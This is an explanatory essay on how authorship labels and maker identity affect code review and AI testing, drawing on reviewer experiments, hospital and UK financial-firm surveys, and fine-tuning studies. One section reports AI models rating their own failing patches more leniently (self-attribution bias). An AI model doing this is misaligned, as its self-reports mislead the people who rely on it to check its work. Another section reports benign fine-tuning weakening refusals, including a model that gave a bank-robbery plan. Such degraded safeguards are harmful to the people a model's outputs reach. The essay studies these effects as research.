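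Reviewers may also care whether a person is responsible for the code. The Microsoft label described a human author who had used AI as a tool, whereas reviewers in a 2020 experiment by Yu Huang and colleagues thought that some changes came entirely from a machine. The 37 students who took part accepted changes with the machine label slightly less often, according to *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026). The experiment predates today's language models, and students in 2020 had good reason to doubt that a machine could repair software.

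Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, analyzed the choices of 79 master's students and 14 professionals. Each participant looked at four real security flaws and, for each, chose between two patches, or repairs, that language models had written. After each choice, the researchers said that a language model had written one patch and, falsely, that a person had written the other, then let the participant choose again. Participants switched in 32 of the 186 cases (17.2%) where they heard that a language model had written their preferred patch, and in 12 of the 186 cases (6.5%) where they heard that a person had written it.

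Some people switch just because they get a second chance, so the difference of about 11 percentage points between the two labels is a better estimate of the label's effect than the 17%. That difference came entirely from the students, who switched away from "AI" patches 19% of the time and from "human" ones 6% of the time. The professionals switched 7% of the time under both labels, but they made only 28 choices under each, too few to rule out a gap as large as the students'.

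Most participants judged the code before they learned about its author, and most of them kept their choice. A buyer usually knows the vendor's name before any testing, so they could start with an opinion of the product and then look for evidence to match. The experiment can't show how strong that effect would be.

### How much of a real gap is bias?

Butler and colleagues also tried to work out how much of a difference seen in real code reviews is due to the author's job title. In a separate study of more than two million code reviews at Google, Emerson Murphy-Hill and colleagues had found that senior engineers faced 62% lower odds of strong pushback than junior ones, after controlling for factors such as the size of the change. The senior engineers may have written better code, reviewers may have treated them more gently, or both.

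To compare this with the Microsoft experiment, the researchers had to express both results in the same units. Odds that are 62% lower correspond to an odds ratio of 0.38. A standard formula converts an odds ratio into a *d*:

*d* = ln(0.38) × √3/π ≈ −0.53.

At Microsoft, where the code was identical, a senior title raised competence ratings by 0.178 standard deviations. The gap at Google was 0.53, so on this estimate bias explains about a third of it. Real differences in the engineers' code or tasks could explain the rest.

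The estimate is very rough, as Butler and colleagues acknowledge, because it compares ratings in an experiment at one company with arguments during real work at another. The method is still useful for surveys of AI builders and buyers. If hospitals test vendors' models less than their own, an experiment that changes only the maker's name could help estimate how much of the gap is due to beliefs about who made the model. Without such an experiment, those beliefs could account for anywhere from none to all of the gap.

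### Ratings, effort and faults found

A reviewer can give code a low rating without examining it any harder. In the formula for when to stop testing, a rating is closer to a measure of *p*, the reviewer's estimate of how likely a fault is, than of *s*, the hours spent looking for one. A higher *p* doesn't always lead to a higher *s*, as with the engineer who rejects a vendor's model without testing it.

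In the Microsoft experiment, researchers planted two bugs in each of two pieces of code, four in a third, and none in the fourth. Butler and colleagues report ratings and the number of comments, but not how many of the planted bugs each reviewer found. Reviewers rated code lower when it was attributed to a junior engineer, but neither the junior title nor the AI label changed the number of comments. Some reviewers left no comments, even on code with planted bugs, so partway through the study the researchers began to require at least one.

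In one of two smaller studies that measured effort more directly, Ningzhi Tang and colleagues (2024) gave 28 students code from a language model to check and repair, and varied whether the students knew where it had come from. According to Rahman and colleagues, knowing made the students put more effort into some kinds of checking and improved their performance. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* notes that participants could not reliably recognize machine-written code without help, so the label gave them information they would otherwise have lacked. This is the best sign that an author label can increase scrutiny and not just lower people's opinion of the code, but it comes from a small group working on short pieces of code.

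The other study, by Shamse Yabesi and colleagues, tracked students' eyes while they reviewed code. The author's seniority did not change how good the students thought the code was, but it affected how long they spent on it. Butler and colleagues found the opposite pattern among professionals, whose ratings changed while their number of comments did not. The studies don't contradict each other, because they used different measures and different kinds of reviewers, but they show that a researcher who measures only ratings or only effort could miss the effect of a label.

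For safety, the most useful outcome to measure is whether reviewers let faulty work through. Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) measured this in *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*. They asked 385 developers to accept or reject a proposed code change, which was correct in some cases and incorrect in others. They varied the complexity of the code and whether the change was said to come from a person or an AI. They report that the label had no statistically supported effect, but that developers accepted more incorrect changes when the code was more complex. If this holds for AI systems, an organization concerned about missed faults should worry more about how hard a system is to understand than about who is said to have made it.

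### What reviewers say they do

Reviewers describe a much larger difference than most of these experiments have found. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 software practitioners from 31 countries and asked them matching questions about changes written by people and changes written mainly by AI. For AI-written changes, 61.1% said they required more evidence before approval, 27.6% required about the same and 11.3% required less. In addition, 64.9% said they started with less trust in AI-written changes.

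| What reviewers said | Changes by people | Changes mainly by AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Would block a change while part of it remained uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Would approve it and record the uncertainty | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Mainly need tests of the risky behavior before approving | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Mainly need to reason through the critical cases themselves | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Run or inspect tests when the logic is difficult | 52.1% | 65.0% |
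| Rewrite part of the logic to check it | 11.1% | 20.5% |
| Would stop reviewing if nobody clearly owned the change | 14.6% | 29.3% |

These answers suggest that whether code comes from a person or an AI affects how respondents check it more than how much they check it. On average, they chose 3.03 ways of verifying difficult code written by people and 2.90 for code written by AI. With AI-written code, they relied less on the author's explanations and more on tests and their own reasoning. The survey did not measure how long these checks take.

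The survey and experimental results differ partly because respondents were probably thinking of AI-written changes that differed from human-written ones. Of the 158 who explained why AI-written changes are harder to approve, 41% mentioned that AI misses the context of the project, and 27% mentioned the size or number of the changes. A reviewer who asks for more evidence because a change is long and was written without regard for how the rest of the software works is responding to the change's faults as well as its author. Experiments with identical code deliberately remove those differences.

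The survey's design may also have enlarged the gap. Respondents saw the question about people's code first and the matching question about AI's code on the same page. This invites people to look for a difference, even though they could answer that there was none. An engineer who sees one piece of code with one label isn't prompted to make that comparison.

People are also poor judges of what affects them. Butler and colleagues mention an eye-tracking study in which every programmer looked at the author's profile picture but only 2% reported doing so. In the experiment with false labels, more than 70% of participants' explanations for their final choice did not mention who had written the patches. If an AI company asks its testers whether they go easier on the company's own models, their answers may therefore not match their behavior.

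Evidence from records of real reviews is mixed. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a second paper from the same survey, cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-written code. But it also cites a study in which many AI-written changes received no review at all. AI-written changes may therefore be more likely to escape review, yet get more attention when someone does review them. Neither study isolates the effect of the label, because the AI-written changes differed from the human-written ones. Respondents to the survey itself were willing to review AI-written work if it was limited in scope, well tested and had a person who would answer for it.

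### When an AI model reviews its own work

Organizations also let AI models do the checking. A coding agent, a model that can edit and run software, may write a change and then decide whether it is good enough to use. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) studied this arrangement with ten models in *Self-Attribution Bias*. The title refers to a model's tendency to rate an action more favorably when the conversation presents it as the model's own.

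In their test of code correctness, the researchers had models write patches for real software problems from the SWE-bench collection. They chose problems that a weaker model had failed to solve, so that mistakes would be common. Each model then rated how likely its patch was to be correct, and automatic tests checked whether the patch worked. The models gave their ratings in three settings. In the first, the model saw the patch in a new conversation, as part of a user message, with nothing to suggest who had written it. In the second, the model wrote the patch and rated it in its next turn, after the user asked for a rating. In the third, it wrote and rated the patch in a single turn.

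The researchers measured how well the ratings separated working patches from failing ones with a number called AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It has a simple meaning. Pick one patch that passes the tests and one that fails, both at random. The AUROC is the probability that the passing patch has the higher rating, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = P(*r*(pass) > *r*(fail)) + ½ P(*r*(pass) = *r*(fail)).

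A perfect reviewer scores 1, and a reviewer who guesses scores 0.5.

The AUROC was 0.99 when the model rated the patch in a new conversation, 0.92 when it did so in the turn after writing it, and 0.89 when it did so in the same turn. This means the model put about 1 pair of patches in 100 in the wrong order in a new conversation, compared with about 11 in 100 when it rated them in the same turn it wrote them.

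The drop in AUROC shows that the models did more than raise every rating equally. Adding two points to every rating would leave the order of the patches, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged. Khullar and colleagues found that ratings rose more for failing patches than for working ones, so the models were most lenient where leniency does the most harm. Trouche and colleagues saw something similar in people, who could not tell their good arguments from their bad ones until they thought the arguments were someone else's.

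The layout of the conversation alone does not explain the drop. When the researchers put another model's code in the same position, as if the reviewing model had written it, the AUROC stayed at 0.99. Explicit claims about authorship in the instructions also had little effect. In a related test with insecure code, the researchers told models that they had written the code, told them that another model had, or didn't mention the author. Average ratings usually differed by less than half a point out of ten. The bias was strongest when the model really had written the code and the conversation showed that it had.

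The idea of an authorship belief therefore applies poorly to AI models. A sentence about the author made students switch patches but hardly affected the models. An organization that tests an AI reviewer by adding "you wrote this" to stock examples would probably find no bias and wrongly conclude that the reviewer can check its own work. Stock examples written by other models or by people would mislead the organization for the same reason.

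Khullar and colleagues tested short tasks, not the long series of actions that agents now perform. The newest models they tested date from 2025, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones. The effect didn't appear in every combination of model and task.

Self-attribution bias differs from self-preference, a previously described tendency of models to favor their own output over someone else's. In 2024, Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng showed that GPT-4 could recognize its own texts, and they linked this ability to a preference for them. Later work suggested that models favor text that is predictable to them, which includes their own, and the output of closely related models. But the texts in such comparisons differ, so a strong model may prefer its own answer because it is better. Self-attribution bias is a difference between two ratings of the same text, so the quality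 of the text can't explain it.

When a model judges its own work in a new conversation, the signs that it wrote the work are gone, but the text is just as familiar to it. A different model from the same company might share some of its preference for such text. An organization that uses one model to check another therefore needs to know how closely the two are related and how the conversation presents the work.

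### From a few lines of code to a whole system

The results on AI reviewers apply most directly to organizations, because organizations already use models as reviewers. They also apply regardless of who built the model. A buyer that lets a purchased coding agent approve its own changes has the same problem as the company that trained the agent, even though nobody at the buyer feels pride in having built it. An organization could be strict with a vendor's product and still rely on that product's lenient reviews of its own work.

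The results on people are harder to apply. A reviewer can read a short patch from beginning to end, but nobody can read a large AI model that way. Butler and colleagues cite older research in which people judged coworkers' expertise by their status when they had little else to go on. A hospital committee that sees only a vendor's brochure and a table of accuracy figures has less to go on than a programmer who can read the code, so the maker's name could affect the committee more than a label affected the engineers. But organizations often have weeks instead of minutes, several reviewers, and rules that require certain tests regardless of who made the system.

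Little-known vendors might face a penalty similar to the one for junior engineers. Buyers could rate such a vendor's system lower than the same system from a famous company, yet run no more tests on it. That would be unfair to the vendor and would make nobody safer. It could reduce safety if the buyer then chose a worse product from the famous company.

Knowing that someone else has tested a system may matter as much as knowing who made it. In the patch experiment, Iannone and colleagues told everyone that the patches had already passed the relevant tests. Professionals mentioned security in 27% of their reasons for choosing a patch, and students in 49%. The researchers suggest that the professionals trusted the earlier tests and considered other qualities instead, such as good coding practice. If so, a buyer with experienced staff might do less security testing if the vendor says it has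 already done it. The researchers' explanation is only a guess, since every participant got the same information about the tests.

An experiment with whole systems would also need many participants. By a common rule of thumb, a comparison of two groups needs about 16/*d*² participants in each to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size *d*. If the maker's name affected teams as much as a junior title affected the Microsoft engineers (*d* of about 0.18), researchers would need nearly 500 teams in each group. Even if the effect were as large as the AI penalty at the Chinese company (*d* = 0.31), they would need about 170 in each. Few researchers could recruit that many teams and pay for days of testing by each. They would need fewer if every team tested several systems under different labels, but the teams might then guess the experiment's purpose.

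## Surveys of organizations that build AI and organizations that buy it

Surveys can reach far more organizations than an experiment with whole AI systems could, but organizations choose whether to build or buy, so any difference in testing may come from whatever led them to that choice. The best data are on US hospitals. The American Hospital Association regularly sends each hospital's chief executive a questionnaire on information technology, which the chief information officer usually fills in. In 2023 the association began asking who had developed the hospital's predictive models and what share of them the hospital had tested on its own data.

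### Hospitals that build models test more

Paige Nong and colleagues analyzed the 2023 answers in the journal Health Affairs in January 2025. Of the 2,425 hospitals in their sample, 65% used predictive models. Among these, 61% had tested all or most of their models for accuracy on their own data, but only 44% had done the same for bias, meaning whether a model makes more mistakes for some groups of patients than for others. *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools for accuracy* (McDill, 2025) reports that hospitals that had developed their own models were more likely to run both kinds of test. Healthcare Dive and other news outlets reported this difference but not its size.

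Nong and colleagues think the reason is skill. Fierce Healthcare quotes their view that developing models and testing them locally require similar technical expertise. For either task, a hospital needs people who can extract patient records, match each prediction with what later happened to the patient, and calculate error rates. Without them, a hospital may be unable to run a useful test, even if it has little trust in its vendor.

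The survey found that hospitals with their own models test more than hospitals that only buy, which is the opposite of what we would expect if people went easy on their own work and nothing else mattered. But the survey compares whole hospitals, and favoritism would appear as a difference between models in the same hospital. Suppose hospital A tests six of the ten models it built and nine of the ten it bought, while hospital B, which has no data team, buys ten models and tests four. Hospital A has tested 15 of its 20 models and answers "most", while hospital B answers "some". Hospital A looks more careful in the survey even though it goes easier on its own models.

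The survey question also favors builders. It asks how many models the hospital has evaluated using data from the hospital or its health system. A team that trains a readmission model on its own hospital's records will normally set some records aside to measure accuracy, so the hospital can truthfully count the model as evaluated without extra work. A buyer has to start a separate project. This can't be the whole explanation, because hospitals with their own models also tested more for bias, which developers can easily leave out.

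Builders might also be stricter with their own work. Menon and Pfeffer's account of rivalry and close inspection inside companies predicts that colleagues' models get a harder review than outsiders' models. The hospital data fit this prediction and the skills explanation equally well. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher would need to know whether skilled hospitals also test their vendors' models more.

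Federal rules don't seem to explain the difference. Nong and colleagues pointed out that federal regulation didn't cover hospitals' self-developed models, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers* (2025). A 2024 rule gave buyers some help by requiring developers of certified health software to provide users with information for evaluating AI tools, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists, but it came too late to affect the 2023 answers.

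Hospitals that used models to predict risks for inpatients were more likely to report local testing than those that used them for outpatient follow-up or billing. Nong and colleagues suggest that hospitals may wrongly see administrative uses as low-risk. Uses also differed by the source of the model. In the 2024 survey, 53% of hospitals with predictive AI from their record vendor used predictive AI to recommend treatments, compared with 16% of those whose models came only from elsewhere. For billing, the figures were 58% and 73%. Comparing vendors' models with other models therefore partly means comparing medical tasks with administrative ones.

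### More testing without more building

US hospitals tested their models more thoroughly in 2024 than in 2023. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of hospitals that tested all or most of their models rose from 62.6% to 70.7% for accuracy and from 45% to 56.9% for bias. The higher figures in some summaries of the 2024 survey, 82% for accuracy and 74% for bias, include hospitals that tested only some or a few of their models. By that measure, the 2023 figures were 80% and 73%, so most of the improvement came from hospitals that already tested some models and began testing more of them.

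Even the stricter measure depends on which hospitals a researcher counts. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* reports 2024 figures of 65.6% and 52.9%. It includes hospitals whose models were not built into their record software, and these hospitals may test less. By its count, nearly a third of hospitals with predictive models did none of the three checks (accuracy, bias and monitoring after launch) on most of their models.

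If building models were what made hospitals test, the two should rise and fall together. The hospital association's figures for hospitals with predictive AI show no such pattern:

| Group of hospitals | Had self-developed models, 2023 | Had self-developed models, 2024 | Tested all or most models for accuracy, 2023 | Tested all or most models for accuracy, 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 54% | 50% | 63% | 71% |
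| In a multi-hospital system | 58% | 55% | 66% | 76% |
| Independent | 30% | 23% | 44% | 41% |
| Customers of the leading record vendor | 50% | 56% | 69% | 80% |
| Customers of other record vendors | 59% | 38% | 53% | 52% |
| For-profit | 83% | 43% | 85% | 83% |

In 2023, hospitals that used the leading health record vendor were less likely than other vendors' customers to have developed their own models, but more likely to test models. Among for-profit hospitals, the share with self-developed models fell by 40 percentage points in a year, while testing hardly changed. If hospitals had been testing out of pride in their own models or a sense of responsibility for them, testing should have fallen too. Skilled staff could explain why it didn't, since they remain useful when a hospital switches to other companies' models.

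The for-profit result is weaker than it looks because many of these hospitals belong to large chains. One head office may have changed its answer for dozens of hospitals without any of them changing their software. The group of hospitals that responded also differed between the two years. The table still suggests that belonging to a hospital system matters more than building models. A system can pay for one central team to test models for all its members, including those that have never built one.

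### Adopting the vendor's next product

Hospitals' early use of generative AI gives some evidence of how much they trust their vendors. *Uptake of Generative AI* compared hospitals that already used a language model in their record software in 2024 with hospitals that planned to within a year. Among these hospitals, those that used their record vendor's predictive models were 22.4 percentage points more likely to have already started, after accounting for size, ownership, finances and other characteristics.

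Hospitals that ran all three checks on most of their predictive models were 12.1 percentage points less likely to have started adopting generative AI than hospitals that ran only one. The researchers think these hospitals have the technical ability to adopt it but want more evidence first. Hospitals that ran none of the checks were also slower to start, so less checking did not always mean earlier adoption.

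These results fit the idea that buyers defer to a vendor they know, but convenience alone could produce the same pattern, because a hospital can switch on a feature in software it already has much more easily than it can connect an outside company's product. The researchers also warn that their study does not establish causes. The survey covered testing of predictive models in general but had no question about testing the new language model before using it.

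### What an answer about testing can hide

A hospital that says it tested a model for accuracy may have done a careful study or a quick calculation. The difference matters because a careful study can contradict the vendor's figures, as one did for Epic's widely used sepsis model.

Even a competent test may not tell a small hospital much. Suppose a vendor reports that its model catches 80% of patients who later deteriorate. A hospital checks this against 50 such patients and also gets 80%. For a proportion *p* measured on *n* patients, the approximate 95% margin of error is

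1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2/50) ≈ 0.11.

The true figure for that hospital could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 91%. With 500 patients, the range would narrow to about 76% to 84%. Small rural hospitals rarely have that many cases, so they can miss serious faults no matter how hard they try to find them. They are also less likely to build their own models, which adds to the apparent difference between builders and buyers.

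The percentage of models tested is also a poor measure of effort. A hospital that tests 25 of its 40 models answers "most", as does one that tests two of its three. In the 2025 survey, Richwine and colleagues found that hospitals with self-developed AI used AI for 1.7 more purposes on average than otherwise similar hospitals without self-developed AI. If they also have more models, they have to test more of them to give the same answer.

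Only one person answers the survey for each hospital, and that person may not know what every department does. In 2024, 15% of hospitals with predictive AI answered "don't know" when asked about testing for accuracy, and 21% did when asked about testing for bias. The people who test a model are often not the people who developed it. When asked who was accountable for evaluating predictive models, 66% of hospitals in the same survey named a committee or task force for such models, 60% named department heads and 41% named information technology staff (hospitals could choose several answers). A committee member who had no part in building a model may feel no ownership of it, even if the hospital counts it as its own.

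Respondents may also exaggerate how much they test, since they know that testing medical software is the responsible thing to do. If builders and buyers exaggerate equally, the comparison between them might still be valid, but builders may be under more pressure to say they tested something they made. Researchers could check the answers by asking a random sample of hospitals for their test reports.

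Hospitals that don't respond may also differ from those that do. Between 51% and 58% of hospitals responded in each year from 2023 to 2025. Huang and colleagues found that those that didn't respond in 2023 and 2024 were more likely to be small, rural and outside a hospital system. They corrected for this by giving more weight to responses from the kinds of hospitals that tended not to respond. They acknowledge that this doesn't correct for differences the survey didn't record. For example, a rural hospital that doesn't respond might also check its software less than one that does.

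### Who counts as a builder

The share of hospitals that were unsure who made their models rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 16.8% in 2024, according to Huang and colleagues. Hospitals may have lost track as they acquired more software, but such a sudden jump could also come from a few large chains answering "don't know" for all their members. A similar number answered "don't know" about testing, which suggests that some respondents knew little about their hospital's AI in general.

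An organization that doesn't know who made a model can't favor or distrust the maker, and it can't easily ask the maker for test results or report a fault. Theories about pride and suspicion of outsiders apply only when people have some belief about the maker, and nobody may have thought much about who made many hospital systems.

Hospitals that name a source may use "self-developed" loosely, for commercial models they have modified, as Richwine and colleagues suspect. In the 2025 survey, 55% of hospitals with predictive AI reported self-developed models, compared with 29% of those with generative AI. A hospital with a statistician and enough records can train its own model to predict readmissions, but hardly any hospital could train a large language model from scratch. Loose use of the term is therefore probably a bigger problem for generative AI than for the predictive models that Nong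 and colleagues studied.

Counting adapters as builders can hide a real difference. Suppose that 80% of true builders test most of their models, and that only 50% of buyers and adapters do. If a quarter of the hospitals in the "self-developed" group are true builders and the rest are adapters, the share of the group that tests most of its models will be

0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 50% = 57.5%.

The survey would then show a gap of 7.5 percentage points between builders and buyers, although the real gap is 30.

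The loose answers may be more useful than accurate ones for studying beliefs about who made a system. A respondent who ticks "self-developed" for a commercial model with a few added instructions gives some evidence of whom they regard as its maker. But they may have ticked the box only because no other answer fitted, and they may not be the person who tests the model.

The spread of adapted models also offers a way to test the skills explanation. Writing instructions for a language model takes much less statistical knowledge than training a risk model. If skill explains the link between building and testing, the link should weaken as more hospitals count such adaptations as their own work. If hospitals test their own tools because they feel responsible for them, the link should stay strong. Richwine and colleagues studied adoption and sources, not testing, so their results can't show which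 explanation is right.

### British banks and insurers

British financial firms say they understand the AI they build better than the AI they get from other companies. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, found that third parties supplied a third of the firms' AI uses, up from 17% in 2022. Among firms using or planning to use AI, 46% said they had only a "partial understanding" of the technologies they used, and 34% said they had a "complete understanding". The report attributes the lack of complete understanding largely to third-party models.

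Firms rated 16% of the third-party systems as highly important to the business, the same share as for all their AI. Third-party systems made up 64% of AI uses in risk and compliance, where a fault could affect how well a firm notices its other problems.

A bank that can't see how a vendor's model works may test it poorly because it doesn't know where to look for faults. It may also be more suspicious of the model and test it more. In the 2024 survey, firms described how they evaluate third-party AI compared with other outside technology. Some applied their existing procedures, and some had added conditions for AI. These answers don't show whether the firms check outside AI more or less than their own.

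The Bank of England published the fourth edition of the survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), in October. By then, 86% of firms had adopted AI (Jakubowski 2026, *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*). Third-party AI was in 53% of the systems that firms considered most important (Wraight 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). The 2024 figure of a third covered all uses of AI, so the two figures don't show that the share rose.

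*AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news article based on the Financial Times's coverage of the survey, reports that only 24% of firms said they understood these third-party systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the vendors' assurances about safety. About 100 firms completed the questionnaire, and regulators did not check the answers against the firms' records.

The 81% figure is the closest these surveys come to measuring deference to outside makers directly, but it is hard to interpret without a matching figure for in-house systems. A bank's risk managers might also rely mainly on what their own developers tell them. If 81% of firms did that too, their reliance would not depend on who made the system. Firms might also rely on assurances because they lack knowledge, not because they trust the maker. Since 76% of firms did not claim to understand the systems in depth, the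 firms that relied on assurances could be nearly the same ones that couldn't judge the systems themselves.

Bank supervisors expect banks to check the models they use, whoever made them, so a bank may have a written procedure for checking a vendor's model where a hospital has none. If banks with such procedures still rely mainly on vendors' assurances, the procedures may require documents more than tests. The news reports don't describe what firms did with the assurances they received.

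### Do bought systems fail more often?

A 2023 survey of many industries by MIT Sloan Management Review and the consulting firm BCG attributed 55% of AI failures to third-party tools. That figure alone is not a reason to distrust vendors, because it doesn't show how much of the AI in use came from third parties. If nearly all of it did, 55% would be a low share of the failures.

Let *f* be the third-party share of failures and *q* the third-party share of all AI uses. The failure rate of third-party tools is proportional to *f*/*q*, and that of in-house tools to (1 − *f*)/(1 − *q*). Dividing one by the other gives the relative failure rate:

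*R* = [*f*/(1 − *f*)] × [(1 − *q*)/*q*].

With *f* = 0.55, the result depends heavily on *q*:

| Third-party share of AI uses | Failure rate of third-party tools compared with in-house tools |
| --- | --- |
| 17% (British financial firms in 2022) | 6.0 times as high |
| 33% (British financial firms in 2024) | 2.5 times as high |
| 40% | 1.8 times as high |
| 55% | The same |
| 70% | About half as high |

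The British percentages come from different firms than the 2023 survey, so they only illustrate how much this share can vary. If the share were 40%, the survey's headline result would give a company good reason to check bought tools harder than its own, but if it were 70%, the same result would be an argument for the opposite.

Even the right *q* would give only the rate of noticed failures. Suppose third-party tools make up 70% of uses and appear to fail about half as often as in-house tools. If companies notice 80% of in-house failures but only 40% of third-party ones, the two kinds of tool fail about equally often. A company that monitors third-party tools less closely because it trusts its vendors too much could therefore collect failure figures that seem to justify its trust.

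Survey respondents may also disagree about who is to blame for a failure. When a company adapts a vendor's model with instructions that cause it to give harmful advice, the company may record a third-party failure while the vendor considers it the customer's mistake. The answer then depends on whom respondents see as the system's author, and researchers want to measure the effects of that same belief. Companies that only buy AI can't report in-house failures, so including more of them in a survey raises the third-party share of reported failures even if no tool becomes less reliable.

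### Asking about each model

A survey could avoid many of these problems by asking about individual models instead of whole organizations. For each model, a hospital would report who made it, what it does and how many hours staff spent testing it. A researcher could then estimate

*T*ₕₘ = *α*ₕ + *β* × own*ₕₘ* + *γ* × risk*ₕₘ* + *ε*ₕₘ,

where *T* is the testing time for model *m* at hospital *h*, "own" is 1 for a self-developed model and 0 for a vendor's, and "risk" measures how much harm an error could do. The term *α*ₕ captures everything that affects all of a hospital's models equally, such as its wealth and the general skill of its staff, and *ε* covers the remaining variation. A negative *β* would mean that hospitals test their own models less than equally risky models from vendors.

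For each of 16 uses of AI, the 2025 questionnaire asked whether the tool came from the record vendor or from another source, but "another source" covered both outside companies and the hospital itself. Splitting that answer and adding a question about testing would make it possible to compare how hospitals test tools from each source. Clinical decision support, software that advises doctors on treatment, would be a good place to start because 41% of the hospitals that used AI for it had tools from both their record vendor and another source.

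A difference found this way could still come from access or knowledge, since the same hospital knows more about a model it trained than about one it bought. To isolate the effect of belief, researchers could look for hospitals that had made similar small changes to the same commercial model. Some would probably call the result "self-developed" and others would name the vendor. Researchers could then compare how hard the two groups tested it, knowing that the actual maker was the same. The hospitals would have chosen their own labels, though, so the groups might also differ in other ways.

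## What organizations that adapt another company's model test and publish

A company that adapts another company's model can see itself as an author or as a customer, and it may switch between the two. It can say that it made the model when the product does well, and blame the company that trained the base model when the product causes harm. Such a company might be lenient in checking both its own changes and the base model, trusting the changes because it made them and the base because a well-known builder has already tested it.

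The coding company Cursor shows the first half of this pattern. Its launch materials for Composer 2 in March 2026 presented the model as Cursor's own and did not name the base, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*. A co-founder, Aman Sanger, later called the omission "a miss". Moonshot said Cursor had used the model under an authorized commercial partnership, so the dispute was only about credit. Cursor also had a business reason to want its own model. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) explains that the company competes with Anthropic and OpenAI while depending on their models.

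Cursor had some basis for claiming authorship, since one of its employees said that only about a quarter of the pretraining came from the base model. Cursor also published results on its own coding benchmark, where Composer 2 scored 61.3, compared with 44.2 for its predecessor and 58.2 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Cursor later described its training method in a paper, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, but did not disclose the data it had added for the next version, Composer 2.5.

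These disclosures concern coding ability and training, and don't show whether Cursor repeated any safety tests after changing the model. Leaving out Moonshot's name is not evidence that Cursor skipped them. But it did make checking harder for customers, because buyers who didn't know the model was built on Kimi could not look up Kimi's known faults.

### How harmless training data can weaken refusals

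A builder's safety tests apply to the model the builder tested, but fine-tuning changes the model's weights and behavior. Williams and colleagues point out that an organization that adapts a model can unintentionally raise risks, either by damaging the builder's safeguards or by improving a legitimate ability that people can also use to cause harm.

The best-studied safeguard is training chat models to refuse harmful requests. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning could make models less likely to refuse such requests, even when the new training data were harmless. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) cites their work and a later study for the finding that this effect sometimes levels off after as few as 100 examples.

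Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested this on newer models in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, using five ordinary datasets. Three contain general or programming instructions with helpful answers, one contains school mathematics problems, and one contains medical exam questions. They trained most versions on 1,600 examples using LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. They then sent each version 288 harmful requests and had a language model judge whether it complied. A second judge from a different model family gave the same verdict on compliance for 98.7% of the LoRA versions' answers.

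The table gives the share of harmful requests each model complied with. It separates the versions whose share rose by at least 10 percentage points from the rest, with the number of versions in brackets.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After, where compliance rose by 10 points or more | After, in other versions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% | 34–59% (9) | 0.3–1.4% (6) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, all weights trained | 0.7% | 54–84% (9) | None |
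| Qwen3-8B | 3.1% | 23–34% (9) | 1.4–3.8% (6) |
| Qwen3-8B, all weights trained | 3.1% | 41–71% (9) | None |
| Ministral-8B | 24.3% | 46–92% (9) | 22–28% (6) |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7.3% | 18–24% (4) | 2–15% (11) |
| OLMo-2-13B | 1.0% | 12–48% (10) | 0.3–8% (5) |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.4% | 13–36% (7) | 0.7–11% (8) |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1% | 13–22% (9) | 0.3–1.0% (6) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.7% | 11–22% (9) | 0.3–2.8% (6) |

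By this measure, refusals weakened in 84 of the 138 versions. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B refused to explain how to rob a bank. After training on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, one of the instruction datasets, it began its answer with a plan for the robbery. It still refused after training on the mathematics problems.

The evidence on whether narrow, technical data are safe for fine-tuning is mixed. The same mathematics problems raised OLMo-2-13B's compliance by 23 to 35 points. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on them substantially reduced safety in two models, including Llama-3.1-8B, for which Cao and colleagues found almost no loss. The two studies may have trained or tested the model differently. Cao and colleagues also trained each combination of model and data three times with different random starting points, and compliance varied by up to 26 points between runs. An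 adapter therefore can't rely on someone else's result, even for the same base model and data.

The fine-tuned models still represented the difference between harmful and harmless requests, but in versions with weakened refusals, this information no longer led as reliably to a refusal. Before fine-tuning, Cao and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell the two kinds of request apart from a model's internal activity. They applied the same probes after fine-tuning. At the end of the user's request, the probes worked as well as before in every version. At the last position before the answer begins, versions with weakened refusals kept a median of 38% of the original separation, compared with 87% in the other versions. This may affect how an organization should repair its adapted model, but only after it has noticed the problem.

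Noticing it should be cheap. If a model complies with a share *r* of harmful requests, the chance that it refuses all of *n* randomly chosen ones is

(1 − *r*)ⁿ.

If a version of Llama complies with 34% of harmful requests, a test of 20 such requests has about a 0.02% chance of finding no compliance. If a model complies with 11%, a test of 50 has only a 0.3% chance of missing the problem. Anyone who can use a model can send it 50 requests, so cost and lack of access are poor explanations for skipping this test. An adapter that skips it may not know that training on harmless data can make a model less safe, may not have been asked to run the test, or may believe that the builder's results still apply. Only the last reason has much to do with who the adapter thinks made the model.

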